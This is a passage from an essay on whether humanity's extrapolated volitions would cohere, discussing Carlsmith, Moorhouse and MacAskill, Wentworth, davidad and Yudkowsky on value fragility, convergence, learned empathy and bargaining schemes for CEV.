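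The contributor's remedy was to combine people's present wishes first and extrapolate afterwards. That would make agreement easier to find, but some of it would rest on shared ignorance and would break down once people knew more, like the two villages' common wish for a dam. Another reader suggested a separate CEV for each community. Someone objected that this would make the division into communities permanent, even if people would flee from it once they knew more.

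### How extreme optimization enlarges small differences

Yudkowsky has long held that human values are fragile. An AI with every human value except a dislike of boredom might replay one excellent experience forever, and he thinks that future would be almost worthless. In *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked why the same reasoning doesn't apply between humans. Some of his friends would be content with endless bliss, or with wonderful experiences inside a simulation. If they still thought so on reflection, a future shaped by their values would, by Yudkowsky's standard, be little better than one shaped by an AI that only wants to make paperclips.

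Carlsmith argued that the other common reasons for distrusting AIs also apply to humans. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expects the first powerful AIs to have many conflicting drives, and their final goals to depend on how they happen to resolve those conflicts. This also describes people fairly well. Yudkowsky adds that contact with reality corrects false beliefs but not goals, which is as true of humans as of AIs. Carlsmith granted that humans have similar bodies, genes, brains and upbringings, but objected that nobody had shown they are similar enough. He called the hope that people's reflections will converge a convenient and undefended hypothesis.

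Whether slight differences in values matter can depend on how value grows with resources. Suppose an AI has 100 units of resources to divide between pleasure and knowledge, which Ella weights 55 to 45 and Finn weights 45 to 55. If value grows with the logarithm of resources, so that each doubling adds the same amount, Ella's total is 0.55 ln *p* + 0.45 ln *k*, where *p* and *k* are the units spent on pleasure and knowledge. Her total is highest at 55 and 45, where one more unit would add the same amount whether spent on pleasure or knowledge. Finn's is highest at 45 and 55. If value instead grows in proportion to resources, each unit adds 0.55 to Ella's total when spent on pleasure and 0.45 when spent on knowledge, however many units came before. Ella then wants all 100 units spent on pleasure, and Finn wants all 100 spent on knowledge.

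| How value grows | Ella's ideal (pleasure/knowledge) | Finn's ideal | Ella's loss under Finn's ideal | Each one's loss under an even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the logarithm of resources | 55/45 | 45/55 | 2% | 0.5% |
| With the square root of resources | 60/40 | 40/60 | 4% | 1% |
| In proportion to resources | 100/0 | 0/100 | 18% | 9% |

A loss of 2% means Ella would be just as satisfied with 98 units divided her way. The weights are the same in every row, so the opposite ideals in the last row come only from how value grows. Power also matters, because if the AI could move only two units away from an even split, Ella would choose 52/48 and Finn 48/52 even in the last row, and they would hardly notice that they disagreed.

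Still, Ella keeps 82% of the value when Finn gets his way completely, which is far better for her than a world of paperclips. Carlsmith's worry is justified only if one person's ideal leaves out something another can't do without. This could happen if Ella's returns are logarithmic and Finn's are proportional, because Finn would then spend nothing on pleasure, and Ella would rate that below any world with even a little of both goods. It could also happen if people care about very specific things. Carlsmith imagines classical utilitarians who, after long reflection, settle on slightly different conceptions of perfect pleasure, so that each regards the others' universe as wasted.

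Two people who judge most futures similarly might still find each other's favourite future nearly worthless, or they might find it nearly as good as their own. Suppose that Ella's and Finn's ratings of a million possible futures follow bell curves and correlate at 0.9. Ella's favourite will be about 4.9 standard deviations above her average, and Finn will rate it about 4.4 above his, only a tenth less than his own favourite. He would lose nearly everything only if their ratings stopped correlating among the most extreme futures. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who suspects that they do. Alexander compares moral systems to the train lines around San Francisco, which share a long stretch of track and then split towards opposite ends of the map. Carlsmith says that the argument for fragility needs a much better account of when and why the correlation fails.

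This gives defenders of the argument from shared design their best reply. If everyone inherits the same long list of drives and tires of satisfying any one of them, people belong in the top row of the table, where each person would find another's ideal world nearly as good as their own.

Carlsmith expects that very many humans, given complete power, would produce something far better than paperclips, and he did not conclude that people should trust only themselves. He also thinks the fear comes largely from imagining any single agent as dictator of the universe. People have never all wanted the same things, and they live together partly because nobody has that much power. A reader supported him by arguing that if every newcomer with different values made the world worse for us, we should wish there were 800 million people instead of 8 billion, and hardly anyone has reason to wish that.

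### Whether human nature is specific enough

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill ask whether most people would come to agree on what makes the future good and also be moved to bring it about. They assume that only a narrow range of futures would contain most of the possible value, so people would have to agree very closely.

Moorhouse and MacAskill don't think today's agreement counts for much. Nearly everyone values health, wealth and autonomy, but these are useful for almost any purpose, and the agreement will weaken once people have plenty of them and turn to what they want for its own sake. People also conform under pressure. The Mormon church defended polygamy until the United States government pressed it to stop, and in 1890 its president announced a revelation against the practice. People have also reflected very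 little so far, and their views may move apart as they reflect more. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare them to walkers who set off from one spot in different directions. If the directions are random, two walkers will be about 13 metres apart on average after 10 metres, and about 127 miles apart after 100 miles.

Advice from a superintelligent AI would remove mistakes of fact and logic, but people with different starting points could still reach different conclusions by following it. They might also ignore it. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone who is buying their partner a birthday present and suspects that, after countless years of reflection, they would no longer give the partner's interests any special importance. Few people would cancel the present for that reason.

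Moorhouse and MacAskill's central argument is a dilemma. If moral truths exist independently of what people think, the correct view will probably strike people as alien, and many won't want to act on it even if they come to believe it. If there are no such truths, people must settle many questions for themselves, such as which experiences are best and how much of one good is worth giving up for another. Two people could both become utilitarians and still disagree about which kinds of brain produce the most happiness. They call shared human preferences "extremely underpowered" for this task, meaning far too weak to lead people to the same answers out of so many possible ones.

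They therefore doubt the outcome that psychological unity would predict, in which humans converge with one another but not with aliens or AIs. Anything that could guide people to such a narrow target would have to be something in the world, such as the strength of the arguments or the nature of good experiences, and it would guide other minds too. They think it more likely that either hardly anybody converges or many kinds of mind do.

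The dilemma depends heavily on the target being narrow. Someone with logarithmic returns, like Ella in the top row, loses at most 2% anywhere between her ideal and Finn's, so the two don't need to converge on the same narrow target. CEV also requires less than a near-best future, since the AI acts only where people strongly agree.

But great wealth may move people towards the bottom row. Suppose someone gets ln *x* of value from *x* units of personal comfort and 0.01 from each unit spent on a grand project. She spends her first 100 units on comfort, because until then another unit of comfort adds more than 0.01, and she spends everything after that on the project. With 1,000 units, 90% goes to the project, and with a million, 99.99% does. An AI that made everybody enormously rich would therefore give most of the universe to the wishes that people never tire of, and slight differences matter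 most for those wishes.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think it somewhat likely that these insatiable wishes would be generous, but point out that people can also want more and more galaxies as collector's items or shrines to themselves. They estimate that the world's billionaires could spend about $800 billion a year without reducing their fortunes, and give away about $50 billion.

### Whether people inherit empathy or learn it

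Concern for others would be the most useful thing for people to have in common. In *Human Values ≠ Goodness* (November 2025), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth distinguished a person's values from "goodness", which people often treat as the same thing. He argued that a person's values show in the yearning they feel when they imagine something, while "goodness" is what parents, teachers, priests and films tell us we ought to value. The two overlap, above all in love for other people, but they also conflict. Many societies have taught gay men that they should not desire men, which mostly made them ashamed without changing the desire.

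Wentworth thought that most people dislike hurting others, and he attributed the exceptions partly to low innate empathy. A reader answered that most societies in history considered wars of conquest glorious and that slavery was common. The reader added that people usually disposed of orphans until early Christians built the first orphanages. He concluded that human nature without moral teaching is "quite nasty by default", and that people feel as much empathy as they do only because societies have taught it for generations.

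The history shows that people can severely limit their empathy, but it does not show that they lacked it, since a conqueror may have loved his own children. The high heritability of callousness in British twins does not settle the matter either, because heritability concerns only the differences between people.

The answer matters for CEV because the reader thought empathy would fade if the teaching stopped. If he is right, the result of extrapolation depends on the kind of society people are imagined growing up in together, and shared genes would not supply the kindness Yudkowsky hoped for. Wentworth gave a partial reply when he said that a learned value is still a person's own once it arouses real feeling. By that reasoning, extrapolated people could keep their learned empathy, but also a learned love of conquest.

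Readers also pressed Wentworth on the difference between what people want and what they want to want. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, described a twelve-year-old girl who sincerely loves a style of clothing because older girls wear it. Another reader compared a heroin addict with a gay man who hates himself. Both live among people who condemn them, and both say they wish to be rid of a strong desire. The reader thought the addict's wish was right and the gay man's was mistaken.

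The condition that we "were more the people we wished we were" requires an AI to distinguish people's own wishes about themselves from wishes that reflect what their society approves of. If it took all these wishes at face value, it would make each person more like what their society approves of, and people from different societies might end up further apart.

### A goodness that doesn't depend on being human

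Moorhouse and MacAskill left open that many kinds of mind might converge. In *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?*, an AI safety researcher known as davidad defends a similar view. A natural abstraction is a concept, such as "tree", that very different minds would arrive at because it describes the world well. Until 2012, davidad believed that a mind superhuman in every field would also be superhuman at morality. From about 2016, AI systems with great strategic skill and no moral sense persuaded him otherwise. Newer models have changed his mind again. He thinks that at some point between GPT-4 (2023) and Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), the leading AI models grasped what it is to be good and no longer merely mirrored human values.

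If davidad is right, human volitions might cohere for a reason unrelated to a shared evolved design. But these models learned from vast amounts of human writing, so their grasp of goodness could reflect what human cultures have in common. Someone can also understand a concept perfectly without wanting to act on it. For example, a psychopath may know very well what other people call cruel.

In an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares write that their love for friends and neighbours doesn't feel very different from their love for the strange minds humanity might one day build or meet. They add that this is not important to the book's main argument that rushing to build superintelligence will end in catastrophe. That argument doesn't need human volitions to cohere on anything beyond wanting to survive.

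### Bargaining in place of agreement

People who disagree may still compromise. A reader of the 2014 post thought this was the obvious way for CEV to work, since extrapolated people would rather agree on a joint plan than try to conquer one another. On Arbital, Yudkowsky describes a parliament in which each person has limited influence and can use much of it on a single question. In such a parliament, vegans would not need to control the AI to protect animals, because few people would gain much from hurting animals in a world of plenty, and a minority that cared intensely could outweigh them.

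Yudkowsky also argues that people who expect to disagree have a reason to accept such a procedure in advance. Others have little reason to accept an AI that follows only one person's volition, so extrapolating everyone's is the natural choice for them to agree on. He compares this to two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron but agree to let an experiment decide. The comparison is imperfect because the electron has one mass, while Yudkowsky expects people's volitions to differ.

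A commenter doubted that there is only one natural point of agreement. A rich woman might want to weight people by their present influence, and a mother of many children might want to count future generations. He added that growing wealth will end such disputes only if people want only happy lives, but many also want the world itself to be a certain way.

Moorhouse and MacAskill see bargaining as the most promising route to a very good future. If most people want an ordinary, pleasant utopia and a minority wants as much happiness as the universe can hold, the majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they want. People who value bliss and people who value wisdom might fill a society with beings who have both. Superintelligent advisers could find such deals and make them binding.

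These trades depend on people wanting different things. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine Annie and Bob, who both care most about worship but have different gods, and Claudia, who cares about the environment. Annie has more to gain from a deal with Claudia than from one with Bob, although she resembles Bob more. Ella and Finn are in a similar position if value grows in proportion to resources. Their totals always add up to 100, so any gain for one is an equal loss for the other. A shared psychology can therefore make bargaining harder by leading people to compete for the same things.

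Bargaining also rewards threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat them unless he gives her part of his share. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that carrying out even a few such threats could destroy much of the future's value. They are not sure that everyone would accept a legal system that prevented such threats, and they expect the result to depend on who holds power when the bargaining takes place.

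Yudkowsky also proposes a new safeguard against the selfish majority he had imagined in 2004. The volitions of those who built the AI would have a single vote to approve or reject the result. If they reject it, the AI would extrapolate everyone again but leave out the parts of people that would ignore others' welfare if given unchecked power. The builders' volitions would then vote on the new result, and a second rejection would shut the AI down safely.

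The most serious known flaw in Bostrom's original parliament is that a small minority could extort everyone else. Anyone who refuses a deal falls back on a lottery that makes one person dictator at random. In 2023 Yudkowsky added a note to the Arbital page crediting Thomas Cederborg with noticing the problem. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everybody else, this hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, and the other 99% would all create the same heaven. For the 99%, the lottery is then worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is worse than getting nothing. They would therefore do better to agree even if the 1% demanded all the resources in the universe.

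Under that rule, a conscience shared by 99% of humanity would not protect anyone. Yudkowsky accepted that this is reason enough to reject the lottery as a starting point. He added that anyone who could miss the problem, possibly including himself, is not reliably smart enough to implement CEV.
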